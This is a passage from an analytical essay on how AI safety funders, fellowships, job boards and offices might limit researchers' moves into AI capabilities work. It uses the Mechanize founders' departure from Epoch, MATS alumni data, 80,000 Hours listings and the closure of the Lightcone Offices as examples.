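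Mechanize's investors include Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes charitable grants, according to the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle. The company raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million in April 2026, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. By August, Google was negotiating to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, SiliconANGLE reported in *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), citing Business Insider. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) put the price under discussion at more than $1.5 billion, or roughly $43 million per employee.

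Google has since completed the deal, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese article that also relays Business Insider's reporting. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind from August. The final price seems to be unconfirmed.

### Testing the complaints

Holly Elmore replied "You are a traitor" to Besiroglu's announcement. She runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Other critics said that the founders had used safety donors' money against its purpose, and that Mechanize would reuse research the money had paid for.

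The complaint about money concerns what donors wanted their gifts to achieve. Barnett replied that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. He said that no philanthropic money had gone into Mechanize and that, as far as he knew, the grant that funded his Epoch salary had no condition about slowing AI. Nothing public contradicts him. The critic who had accused him of working against donors who wanted to slow AI down corrected the claim to say that the donors wanted to understand AI trends in order to make AI safer. The correction seems right, at least for Coefficient, given how warmly Berger and Oehlsen write about AI progress.

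One critic made a weaker version of the complaint that is harder to dismiss, arguing that an obligation can exist without a written condition. The critic imagined an environmental charity that trains a young lawyer for several years, after which she uses the reputation she gained there to get a lucrative job with a timber company. Most people would think she had treated the charity badly, even if her contract allowed it. Epoch's donors likewise paid for the years in which the founders became known as experts on AI trends, and that reputation presumably helped them find investors. But unlike an environmental charity, Epoch claims not to take a side.

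Another critic pointed out that in early 2023 Epoch was asking for enough money to last until September 2025. If its leaders' views changed during that time, donors would have been supporting an organisation they might not have chosen. Sevilla, Epoch's director, says he helped start it to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. The critic suggested that a nonprofit in this position might owe its donors the unspent money. That may be so, though Epoch's donors had paid for data and forecasts and received them. Even if Epoch did owe its donors money, that wouldn't mean the three founders had taken anything.

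No public document or testimony settles whether Epoch's research was reused in capabilities work. Dyos quoted an X user who took Mechanize's launch as "approximate confirmation" that the research was feeding directly into such work. Barnett said Mechanize had no plans to make meaningful or substantial use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' earlier jobs. A critic correctly replied that "meaningful" left room for some use. Barnett also had a fair complaint, because his accusers offered no evidence and kept treating the charge as open after he denied it.

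The suspicion was understandable, because a benchmark and a training environment are nearly the same thing. Both give a model a task and grade the result, though a training environment's grades help to change the model rather than measure it. Epoch AI also lists a 2025 project with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to build a benchmark for software engineering, the field Mechanize chose. This shows that the founders' experience was relevant, but not that they took any files.

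"Reuse" also covers very different acts, from copying unpublished test questions, which would be a serious breach, to reading Epoch's published papers, which anyone can do. Using knowledge of AI trends falls in between. According to one critic, this knowledge must have helped the founders see that such a company could make money. It very likely did, but an economist who leaves a think tank for a bank also benefits from what they learned there.

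Whether the founders were disloyal depends on what they had led others to believe. Barnett had openly criticised the standard arguments for AI risk for some time, and all three founders had expressed similar doubts on podcasts. They expected AI to make people much richer and wanted that to happen sooner. People who had followed these statements had little reason to feel deceived, although it's less clear what a funder could have learned about the founders' views in 2022. Epoch publicly wished them well. One critic blamed Besiroglu more than Barnett, which seems fair, because Besiroglu, as a co-founder of Epoch, had helped decide how it presented itself to donors.

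Barnett called it absurd that a former employee should have to follow old funders' opinions forever, though few critics were asking for that. One critic compared the case to government service, where rules limit what officials may do for a time after they leave, partly because even the appearance of profiting from the job damages trust. The comparison gives the critics only limited support, because such rules can leave people free to change jobs. American federal law, for example, bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for at least a year but usually lets them take the new job. A similar rule at Epoch would have limited Mechanize's dealings with Epoch but left the company free to operate.

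The planned month of overlap raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. Epoch tests models for AI companies, and two of its staff were about to start selling to such companies. Epoch knew about the plan and may have moved them off sensitive work, but it doesn't appear to have said so.

The most persuasive complaint applies even if nobody broke a promise. People worried about AI share information with forecasters because they trust them not to use it to speed up AI. If a forecaster then founds a capabilities company, those people may share less with the next forecaster. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened after Mechanize.

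### What funders did next

Coefficient went on funding Epoch and gave it more than before. These are all the grants from Coefficient on Epoch's list:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
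| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The list gives only months, so the April 2025 grant may have come before or after the launch. Excluding that grant, Coefficient gave Epoch about $26.1 million after the launch, nearly twice the total from before. Coefficient's spending on AI and its grants to Epoch both grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so Epoch's share seems to have stayed about the same. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Coefficient approved of what had happened.

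The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave Epoch $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. Neither funder appears to have published a rule about grantees' staff who leave for capabilities work, or explained how Mechanize affected its decisions. Coefficient's largest grant since the launch is general support, so the funder apparently didn't respond by restricting how Epoch could spend the money, though the private agreement may contain other conditions.

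Manifund became part of the argument a year after the launch, through its Falcon Fund, an animal welfare fund led by Abramovitch, the Mechanize investor. Abramovitch and Austin (2026) announced the fund in *Manifund's Falcon Fund* on 24 April 2026. The fund makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000, usually within a week, and is particularly interested in how advanced AI will affect animals.

The fund's own page, Manifund's *Falcon Fund*, cites Abramovitch's record as evidence that he can spot talent. In 2023 Manifund gave him $100,000 to distribute, and he backed several people who went on to lead safety work, including Marius Hobbhahn, who was then starting the evaluation group Apollo Research. The page also says that Abramovitch "nudged his friend Ege Erdil to start Mechanize" and offered the company its first investment.

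A reader objected that a company whose founders dismiss the risk of misaligned AI should not count in favour of anyone's safety record. Abramovitch replied that Erdil was starting Mechanize anyway, and that he himself had invested because he expected a good return. The company had no trouble raising money, he said, so his investment had only replaced some of what another investor would have put in. He had given about $450,000 to animal welfare in the previous five months, and would have given less without the investment.

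Abramovitch would have left the story out, but his co-author, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen, had wanted to include it and took responsibility for any errors. Chen now said the nudge had mainly been advice to set up a company instead of a nonprofit. He considered Mechanize good or at least neutral, believed it sold mostly to Anthropic, and didn't accept that the founders had betrayed Epoch or its funders.

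Abramovitch's defence is a replaceability argument, and it may well be correct. But if Erdil needed no encouragement and other investors were waiting, the story is poor evidence of Abramovitch's influence, which it was told to show. Nothing suggests that Falcon Fund money went to Mechanize. Chen was giving his own opinion, not stating Manifund policy.

### What a grant agreement can require

An American charity that accepts a restricted grant has to honour the restriction, and the state attorney general can enforce it. A funder can also pay in instalments, ask for regular reports and require the return of unspent money. It can name key people and stop paying if they leave. Similarly, recipients of US federal research grants need the agency's approval to replace a key person.

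These terms let a funder respond to a departure but not prevent it. Coefficient's $2.74 million grant for a data centre tracker, for example, presumably has to be spent on the tracker, but the people who build it can leave for an AI company as soon as they finish. A restriction also has less effect than it seems to if the nonprofit has other income, because the nonprofit can spend the restricted grant on work it would have done anyway and use the money this frees for something else.

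A clawback is a stronger measure, but it takes money from the wrong party. Under a clause triggered by staff moving to capabilities work, Epoch would have had to repay Coefficient for a decision that three of its staff made, even though it might already have spent the grant on their salaries. Nonprofits that accepted such terms would have good reason to avoid hiring anyone likely to get an attractive offer, and in this field that includes most of the best candidates. Withholding the next instalment is simpler and nearly as effective.

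The obvious alternative is to bind the employees themselves with a non-compete clause, which bars them from certain work after they leave. Such clauses are almost always void in California, where Mechanize and many AI companies have their offices. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. The rule dates from 1872 and is based on the idea that people should be free to earn a living where they choose, and that the public benefits when they can change employers.

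In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions, so a ban on working for five named companies would be as unenforceable as a ban on working in the whole industry. Amendments that took effect in 2024 extended the rule to contracts signed in other states and to contracts that the person being restricted never signed. The second change probably stops a funder from avoiding the law by writing the ban into its agreement with the nonprofit.

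California law also restricts fines for leaving. The state's courts have long treated a financial penalty for competing as a restraint, and since January 2026 a separate statute has barred most new contracts that make workers pay an employer when they quit.

Many other states and the English courts enforce reasonable non-competes, but an employer normally has to show that the clause protects a legitimate interest, such as its trade secrets or its customers. Epoch and Mechanize sell different things to different people, and a court might well decide that keeping a donor happy is not such an interest.

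California allows employers to protect confidential information and to stop staff from running a conflicting business while still employed. An employer can therefore forbid a former researcher to take unpublished test questions to a new job, but it can't define "confidential" so broadly that she can't work in her field. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a state appeal court threw out confidentiality terms that had this effect on a financial trader.

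### A sample clause

No AI safety funder appears to have published a grant clause about departing staff. The one below is an invented example, written to stay within California's rules:

> The grantee will spend this grant only on public research into trends in AI. Until two years after the grant ends, it will not let anyone train AI models, or build products for training them, using unpublished test questions, data or software that the grant paid for. Its staff will accept the same limit in writing. While employed, they will tell the grantee before they start or join a business that sells to AI companies. If the grantee knowingly breaks these terms, it will repay what the funder spent on the material concerned.

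Applied to Mechanize, it gives these results:

| Event or allegation | Under the sample clause |
|---|---|
| Barnett co-founds a capabilities company after leaving Epoch | Allowed |
| Besiroglu and Erdil announce the company while still at Epoch | Allowed if they told Epoch first, which they may have done anyway |
| Mechanize uses Epoch's unpublished questions or tools (unproven) | Breach |
| Mechanize uses Epoch's published research | Allowed |
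| The founders use skills and contacts from their time at Epoch | Allowed |
| Google licenses the technology and hires staff | Allowed |

Only one action in the table is a clear breach, and nobody has shown that it happened. Almost everything that critics know the founders did would have been allowed.

The clause would still have made the dispute more precise. The charge against Barnett was vague, so he could only deny it in general terms. If he had signed a specific promise about unpublished material, he could have said that he had kept it, and Epoch could have said whether it had any reason to doubt him. Funders could easily add such a clause, since many employers already ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements.

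Repayment would add very little. Suppose a $3 million grant pays for 20 years of staff time, at $150,000 a year, and one researcher spends six months writing test questions that a company later uses. If the nonprofit knowingly let this happen, it would owe:

$3,000,000 ÷ 20 × 0.5 = $75,000

That penalty would be painful for a small nonprofit but wouldn't deter the founders of a company worth $500 million, because the nonprofit would pay it. Raising the penalty would hurt the nonprofit more and still cost the founders nothing. Suing the company for taking trade secrets would rightly put the cost on the company. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and the nonprofit would have to prove both that the company took the material and that it had been properly secret.

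### Hiring for shared aims

Because contracts can do little about departures, some people concluded from the Mechanize affair that nonprofits should prefer candidates who care about reducing AI risk, as they are less likely to want to leave for capabilities work. Others thought funders had misjudged Epoch and should consider an organisation's beliefs as well as its proposed project. These are proposals from individuals, and no major funder seems to have made either a public rule.

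A milder option is for a nonprofit's leaders to tell donors once a year what they think about AI risk and whether they want AI to advance faster or slower. Sevilla said he had tried to be open about his views, but he had changed his mind often and explaining every change took time. An annual statement would mostly solve that problem. It should probably cover only the leaders' views, because asking every employee about AI policy comes close to asking about their politics, and California restricts employers' control over employees' political activity.

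Disclosure probably wouldn't have prevented the founding of Mechanize, since the founders' opinions were already public. It would mainly have spared donors a surprise and given those who objected a chance to stop donating.

The objection to hiring by belief is strongest for a forecasting group. Suppose half of all qualified forecasters put the chance that AI will do most office work within ten years at 20 per cent, and the other half put it at 60. A group that hires evenly from both halves will report an average of 40 per cent. A group that hires only people who are alarmed about AI may draw mostly from the second half and report something near 60, about 20 points higher, without any new evidence. Hiring more people of the same kind won't fix this, because averaging cancels out individual mistakes but not the ones they all share.

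Outsiders would also notice if Epoch hired only people who feared AI, and a government that disliked its findings could dismiss them as campaigning. Sevilla points out that two influential and alarming accounts of AI's future, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both. Readers can trust such data partly because the people who collect it don't all want the same conclusion.

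One reply is that an aim differs from a belief, so somebody who thinks the danger is small can still promise not to use a forecasting job as preparation for a capabilities company. Some sceptics could make that promise, but probably not people like the Mechanize founders, who thought that faster AI would do enormous good. They would see the promise as giving up the more valuable work. Any condition strong enough to have stopped Mechanize would probably have kept its founders out of Epoch, which would then have lost whatever they contributed to its forecasts.

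A better reply from critics of Mechanize is that departures like this one also narrow the range of opinion. A funder who has seen sceptics leave to build a capabilities company will be more nervous about funding the next group that employs sceptics. If a modest promise about conduct reassures funders, it may keep more sceptics in forecasting than asking for nothing would. The value of such voluntary promises depends on whether people keep them when they get a much better offer.

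The right balance also depends on what a group produces. A forecasting group publishes most of its work, so people who leave take few secrets with them, and the group gains a lot from internal disagreement. It seems enough for Epoch to protect unpublished test questions and require staff to report outside businesses promptly, without testing what staff believe. A team developing a training method it intends to keep private has less need for colleagues who disagree about whether AI is dangerous, and one person who leaves could give an AI company the whole method. That team has a much stronger case for asking applicants what they would do with the method if they left.

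## Career pledges, training programmes and job boards

A nonprofit usually can't use a contract to stop a researcher from leaving, at least in California, but the researcher can promise not to do capabilities work. The promise works only if the researcher feels bound by it or expects to lose colleagues' respect by breaking it.

### What a pledge would say

No AI safety fellowship or employer appears to publish a pledge about later capabilities work that its fellows or staff must sign, though private agreements may contain one.

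The closest precedent comes from military AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018), 150 companies and more than 2,400 individuals promised that year to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick out and kill a person without a human making the decision.

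Most signers of the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons gave up very little, because nobody was asking them to build such weapons. Google DeepMind signed it, and in February 2025 Google dropped its own broader promise not to build AI for weapons. That didn't necessarily break the 2018 pledge, which covers only weapons that choose their own targets. Signers of a pledge against capabilities work would give up much more, because capabilities work is the main business of the companies that many of them could join.

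*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal posted in May 2026, is aimed at people who already do capabilities work. They would agree to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for some number of months, but only once enough researchers across the frontier companies had made the same promise. Walking away could mean taking unpaid leave, or coming to work and doing only safety projects. A website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the company. The author wanted to survey researchers first about which terms they would accept. The author was not in a position to lead the project, and nobody seems to have launched it.

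The last column of this table is an invented pledge for people who finish a training programme:

| | Weapons pledge (2018) | Walk-out pledge (proposed in 2026) | Trainee pledge (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signers give up | Any part in lethal autonomous weapons | Capabilities work at a frontier company | Training frontier models, or building products for training them |
| For how long | No end date | Some months, once enough people have signed | Two years after the programme |
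| If a signer breaks it | No penalty | No penalty proposed; signers can withdraw | The programme stops inviting them to alumni events |

A programme could ask for its money back instead, but this would hardly deter anyone. MATS, a large fellowship in technical AI safety, offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend. Someone on a $300,000 salary at an AI company earns that much before tax in under three weeks. A California court might also treat the repayment requirement as an unlawful penalty for taking the job.

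### What MATS asks of its applicants

MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Around 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. Applicants describe their motivation at the first stage. On the main research track, a composite score then determines who can apply to individual mentors. Research skills make up half of this score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The score does not measure what applicants plan to do after the programme, though mentors may well ask.

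In MATS's early years, Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, wrote that the ideal applicant had "strong motivation to pursue a career in AI alignment research". This was a preference, and applicants didn't have to promise anything.

A pledge never to work for an AI company would be awkward for MATS, because many of its mentors work for one. Its summer 2026 advertisement lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among the organisations its mentors come from. In a 2024 MATS survey of former fellows, the mentors who had helped most included several safety researchers at AI companies.

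### Where graduates go

The best public figures on careers also come from that survey. It went to everyone from the first four programmes, which ended in summer 2023, and 72 people (46 per cent) answered. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning in alignment and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4 per cent) reported working on capabilities.

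Two more alumni answered too late to be included in the statistics. Counting them would raise the share to 4.1 per cent, though MATS considers that figure misleading because other alumni also answered late.

The three described their jobs in ways that make the category look unreliable. One worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", according to MATS, and another was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to boost AI safety. Alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally counted themselves under alignment, so the survey doesn't show how many worked at AI companies in total. MATS said it would publish where each of the alumni had gone, but doesn't seem to have done so.

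A later, much less flattering figure appears in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving in which "capacity-building" means recruiting and training people. The commenter, who writes of "our alumni", reports that MATS's career records show eight people in safety roles for every one in capabilities. MATS says that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If both figures are right and cover the same people, about 10 per cent do capabilities work, which would be around 45 of its 446 fellows.

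That is seven times the share in the survey. Part of the gap may come from newer cohorts or a different definition, but non-response alone could explain it. If 15 of the roughly 85 people the survey missed were doing capabilities work, the overall share for those early programmes would also be about 10 per cent. People who have left the field for a capabilities job are probably less willing to answer a safety programme's questions.

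| Source of data | Sample | Response rate | In safety work | In capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 46% | 78% | 1.4% |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 123 | Not given | At least half in every cohort | Not given |
| MATS career records, 2026 | Not given | Not a survey | Eight for every one in capabilities | About 10%, if 80% are in safety |
| Profiles from nine fellowships | 647 | Not a survey | Similar to MATS | At most 4.5% at AI companies |
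| ML4Good, 2026 | About 400 | Not given | About 38% | Not given |

MATS's 2025 survey is the newest, but it's hard to use. MATS acknowledges that the alumni who chose to answer were mostly engaged or successful. The share of each cohort that worked at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80 per cent or more in the summary, but 83 to 100 per cent in the accompanying table. The "frontier lab" column is undefined and inconsistent with the other figures, so it can't be used as the share at AI companies.

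The row for nine fellowships comes from a researcher who checked each alumni profile. A third of the alumni were from MATS, and most of the others were from programmes in policy, research or journalism. About 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. This is an upper limit for capabilities work at those companies, because it may include policy and support staff. It doesn't cover capabilities start-ups such as Mechanize. Looking people up avoids the bias that arises when only some alumni answer a survey. However, the researcher sorted the jobs using AI tools and quick personal judgements, and regards the results as a rough guide.

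The figure is much lower for ML4Good, a short training course, whose founder says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni work in the field. The course takes people at an earlier stage, so the others did not necessarily go into capabilities work.

### Whether some capabilities hires are an acceptable cost

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, accepted that training programmes might contribute to capabilities work and called the concern real and important. The usual defence of these programmes is that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities, so extra people make more difference there.

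One commenter on the capacity-building essay illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people to each side, capabilities work grows by 5 per cent and safety work by 50 per cent. The trade-off looks even better if the programme sends eight people into safety for every one it sends into capabilities.

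But the calculation assumes that safety organisations can use the extra people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found a shortage of senior researchers to supervise junior ones, which made employers extremely selective. If nobody can supervise the 500 newcomers, safety work won't grow by half, and many graduates will take jobs that other good candidates would have filled.

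Another commenter doubted that all safety work should count as a benefit, because methods that make current models behave well may also advance capabilities without solving the harder problem of controlling much more capable systems.

The figures also give a founder the same weight as a junior engineer. One reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly because of earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI, and that those efforts were probably harmful overall once the companies are counted. The grantmaker replied that anyone who counts the companies should also count the whole movement that now works on catastrophic risk. They also expected training to speed up AI much less in future, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons. That is probably true of most graduates, but a programme could still train the founder of the next important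 company.

None of the data shows what would have happened without the programmes, which we would need to know to judge replaceability. Most MATS fellows could already program or do research, so some of the 45 might have joined AI companies anyway, and some of the 80 per cent in safety might have gone into safety anyway. In the 2025 survey, alumni most often credited MATS with better research skills, a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference. All of these would also help someone apply to a capabilities team.

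### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours influences where many people apply. In 2023, Coefficient surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours among the four main influences on their careers. The survey covered only this group, so it couldn't measure how many other people 80,000 Hours had influenced to do capabilities work.

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, complained to 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs that its job board listed under AI safety. Some, such as IT support and product manager, had no obvious connection with safety. 80,000 Hours said that its staff had "handpicked" jobs to help with the world's most pressing problems, and its descriptions of the two companies contained no warning. Ellen suspected that at least half of the board's readers knew little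 about the companies' records. He asked 80,000 Hours to add a cautionary line to each listing, with a link to its own advice on avoiding harm.

80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Nine months later, Ellen found that little else had changed and published his complaint.

80,000 Hours replied that it didn't consider safety research at AI companies harmful overall. It said it listed jobs outside safety mainly because they could be the best next step for some readers, and that it only listed roles consistent with its published career advice. But that advice was that readers should take "an enormous amount of care" and that the right choice depended on the person and the role, which is flexible enough to rule out very few jobs. Readers could also apply directly from a listing without seeing the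 advice.

The policy became stricter for OpenAI in 2024, after the leaders of the company's main long-term safety team resigned. In July the manager of the job board said that the board now listed only security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI, because 80,000 Hours had less confidence in the company. The manager also said that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer, and that the board was there to help people work on an important problem or build the skills to do so later. By then, much as Ellen had requested, the board's description of OpenAI said that 80,000 Hours didn't necessarily recommend other jobs at the company, and linked to its article on the possible harms.

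80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have announced a different policy since its 2024 statement, which describes how staff choose which jobs to list and lets them make exceptions. The strict part of the statement applied only to OpenAI, so it doesn't settle whether a product job at Anthropic belongs on the board.

### The case for and against working inside

Beyond the occasional unsuitable listing, Ellen objects that recommending AI companies supplies them with talented engineers and makes them look responsible. A company can point to its safety researchers when it argues against stricter laws, and their presence helps it recruit other idealistic people. He argues that if the researchers can't keep up with the pace of development, their role is close to ceremonial. Another critic asked whether 80,000 Hours was lending the companies its good reputation, as a charity does when it lets a brand use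 its logo.

OpenAI provides some evidence for this. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The announcement brought OpenAI favourable publicity. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken a back seat to products.

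Defenders reply that even a ceremonial job can be useful. Somebody inside can see what the company is doing, and capabilities researchers may take the risks more seriously if they spend time with a colleague who worries about those risks. An employee can also report wrongdoing that outsiders would never discover. Ellen said his view depended on whether employees would report it, and he doubted that they would.

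In 2024, departing OpenAI staff revealed that the company had threatened to take back their shares if they criticised it, and OpenAI dropped those terms. The case shows that insiders can expose bad practice, but the dispute was about employment contracts and did not slow the company's research.

Defenders also say that safety researchers need access to the best models. Kidd thinks this depends on the research topic. He said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that people outside the companies do excellent interpretability work on models behind the frontier. Research on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one probably needs newer models. Access is therefore a good argument for some safety jobs, but it can't justify a product or support role.

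The remaining argument for taking a non-safety job at an AI company, and the main one, is that people can learn skills there and use them elsewhere later. It is also the hardest to check, because the benefit depends on people eventually leaving, and no programme seems to publish how many do.

### What replaceability adds

Some people excuse taking a capabilities job by arguing that someone else would otherwise do it. Critics of AI companies can apply this replaceability argument just as selectively. For example, they may treat each engineer as an important gain for the company but each safety researcher as there only for appearances.

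The effect of a hire depends on how much better that person is than the runner-up, which varies by job. A famous company that advertises for a software engineer gets many strong applicants, so one more from 80,000 Hours changes very little. The listing is therefore less harmful than Ellen suggests, but also less useful. Far fewer people can lead a project on detecting deception in language models, so the gap between first and second choice is probably larger. So replaceability supports something like the rule 80,000 Hours adopted for OpenAI, which was to keep listing specialised safety jobs and drop general ones.

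The applicant's current job matters as well. Suppose a senior researcher at a nonprofit supervises four junior ones who can do very little without her. If she leaves and the nonprofit needs a year to replace her, it loses up to five researcher-years of work. If a new graduate joins a company's safety team after every nonprofit has rejected them, the nonprofits lose nothing. Given the shortage of supervisors that MATS found, job boards should probably be more reluctant to send senior people to AI companies than junior ones.

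Publicity is harder to analyse this way. A company will have a safety team to show to journalists whether or not one particular person joins, so each applicant can truthfully say that their choice makes no difference. But if everyone with the right skills refused, the company would have no credible team. It would also have nobody to find problems in its models, which Ellen seems to accept. He would rather the companies were open about taking risks than hired people for ceremonial roles, though he doesn't expect them to be.

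### Why pledges may fail

The three MATS alumni in "capabilities" show how hard it would be to tell whether somebody had kept a pledge. People could reasonably disagree about whether the person who combined alignment with pretraining had kept it. Kidd goes further, saying on the podcast that "all safety work is capabilities work", because safer systems are more useful and so attract more investment. If he's right, a pledge has to name particular activities or employers to mean anything.

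Naming employers has a different cost. Suppose 100 people finish a programme, and without a pledge 10 of them would do capabilities work and 20 would join safety teams at AI companies. A pledge to avoid those companies stops all 30. Using the numbers from the engineer example at the start, each capabilities hire adds 2 units more than the runner-up would have, and each safety hire adds 3 more:

- Capabilities progress prevented: 10 × 2 = 20 units
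- Safety work lost inside the companies: 20 × 3 = 60 units

The two totals measure different things, so the pledge could still be worthwhile if a unit of capabilities progress does three times as much harm as a unit of safety work does good. The 20 safety researchers might also do equally good work at nonprofits, which would remove most of the loss. But a programme that wants people to do safety work inside AI companies would be foolish to ask for this pledge.

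A voluntary pledge could look effective without changing anybody's career. Suppose 85 of the 100 sign, and only one of them later does capabilities work, compared with nine of the 15 who refused. This would probably be because the people who already wanted to do capabilities work declined to sign. A programme could learn more by inviting a random half of its fellows to sign and comparing the two halves, counting those who refused as part of the invited half. No programme appears to have tried this. With about 120 fellows in a cohort, and perhaps one in ten going into capabilities, a programme would need several cohorts to detect even a fairly large effect.

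People also change their minds. A 25-year-old who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe may decide at 30 that faster progress would save lives. Keeping the pledge would then mean acting against their own judgement, and they may break it with a clear conscience. Limiting the pledge to two years makes this less likely. It would also cover the period when a former fellow's private knowledge is most useful to a company, although someone could still wait for the pledge to expire.

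The walk-out proposal deals with replaceability better than an individual promise can. If a large share of the researchers at every frontier company stopped work in the same month, there wouldn't be enough good candidates to replace them. Nobody has to act until enough others have signed, so no one risks their job on a protest too small to have an effect.

Signers would still risk their jobs once the walk-out began. Foreign researchers on H-1B visas, for example, would have 60 days to find another sponsor if their employer dismissed them. The organisers would also have to confirm that signers worked at the companies, and the author knew of no risk-free way to do this through their work email addresses. Since anyone could withdraw, the published number of signers might fall just before the walk-out.

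A reader of the proposal estimated that the less safety-minded companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would achieve little unless researchers at those companies joined in. The reader also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author thought the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walk-out could make a major difference might be ending.

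## Who may use safety offices and attend safety events

The people who run an office or a conference can influence where researchers work next, even without asking for a pledge, because they choose whom those researchers meet.

### What access is worth

Suppose an engineer from an AI company spends every Friday at a safety office. She gets to know people her company might hire, and they gain a contact who can pass on their CVs. Over lunch she hears about experiments that nobody has written up yet. She can also say that she works alongside well-known safety researchers, which makes her look more trustworthy and helps her employer's reputation a little. She gains this credibility only if the office is selective about who can work there.

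A venue can limit these benefits by setting membership criteria that exclude the engineer. Organisers can also admit people by invitation, which lets them judge each person, usually without giving reasons. They can let her attend but ban recruiting, though a researcher who likes her can still apply to her company the following week. They can also close particular sessions to company staff, but like the secrecy rules inside research groups, this protects unpublished results only if the people in the room don't repeat them.

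The organisers of the EA Global conferences and of two Berkeley offices, Constellation and FAR.Labs, don't appear to publish rules that ban recruiting or close sessions to company staff, though they may do either informally.

### The Lightcone Offices

The founders of one safety office closed it partly because they feared it was helping AI companies. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021. The offices were for people working to prevent human extinction, and for the effective altruists and rationalists (a community interested in clear reasoning) around them. In January 2023, Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and his colleague Ben Pace told members that the offices would close that March. They then published their internal messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

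Between 500 and 600 people used the offices at some point, including guests and people who came to parties. Just over 100 had more or less permanent access. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. Lightcone's own staff time came to roughly $75,000 a year, so the monthly total was:

$70,000 + $35,000 + $5,000 + ($75,000 ÷ 12) ≈ $116,000

That is a little over $1,100 a month for each person with permanent access. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a flexible WeWork space and stayed there. But Pace said cost had little to do with the closure, and he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

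Habryka's main reason was that he had lost faith in the community the offices served. He had assumed that effective altruists and safety researchers were roughly on track to solve important problems, so making them more productive was good for the world. He began to doubt this before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and doubted it much more afterwards. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and turned out to have defrauded his customers.

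Several of Habryka's other reasons concerned capabilities work. Like one critic of training programmes, he thought the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also guessed that reinforcement learning from human feedback had attracted a great deal of investment in AI. He thought Anthropic's plan relied on outsiders trusting its leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. He was unsure about much of this, and suspected that he was gloomy partly because he disliked how professional his social circle had become.

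Pace also had practical complaints. Lightcone was developing a second site, and running two was distracting. It was hard to experiment because people who rely on a desk don't want the office to keep changing. He saw few new projects come out of the offices, except between people who already had a long history together. If he was right, shared space produces fewer collaborations than its supporters hope, though it could still help people find jobs.

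The worry about jobs came up most clearly in the comments on the post, where a reader asked what harm the offices themselves were doing. A co-author, apparently Habryka, replied that "a huge component" of the offices had been "causing people to work at those organizations", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. He gave no figures, and Lightcone doesn't seem to have published any. Another reader had the impression that people at the offices strongly disapproved of speeding up AI. Both accounts could be accurate, since someone can hold that view and still take a safety job at Anthropic.

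### Whether Lightcone could have filtered its members

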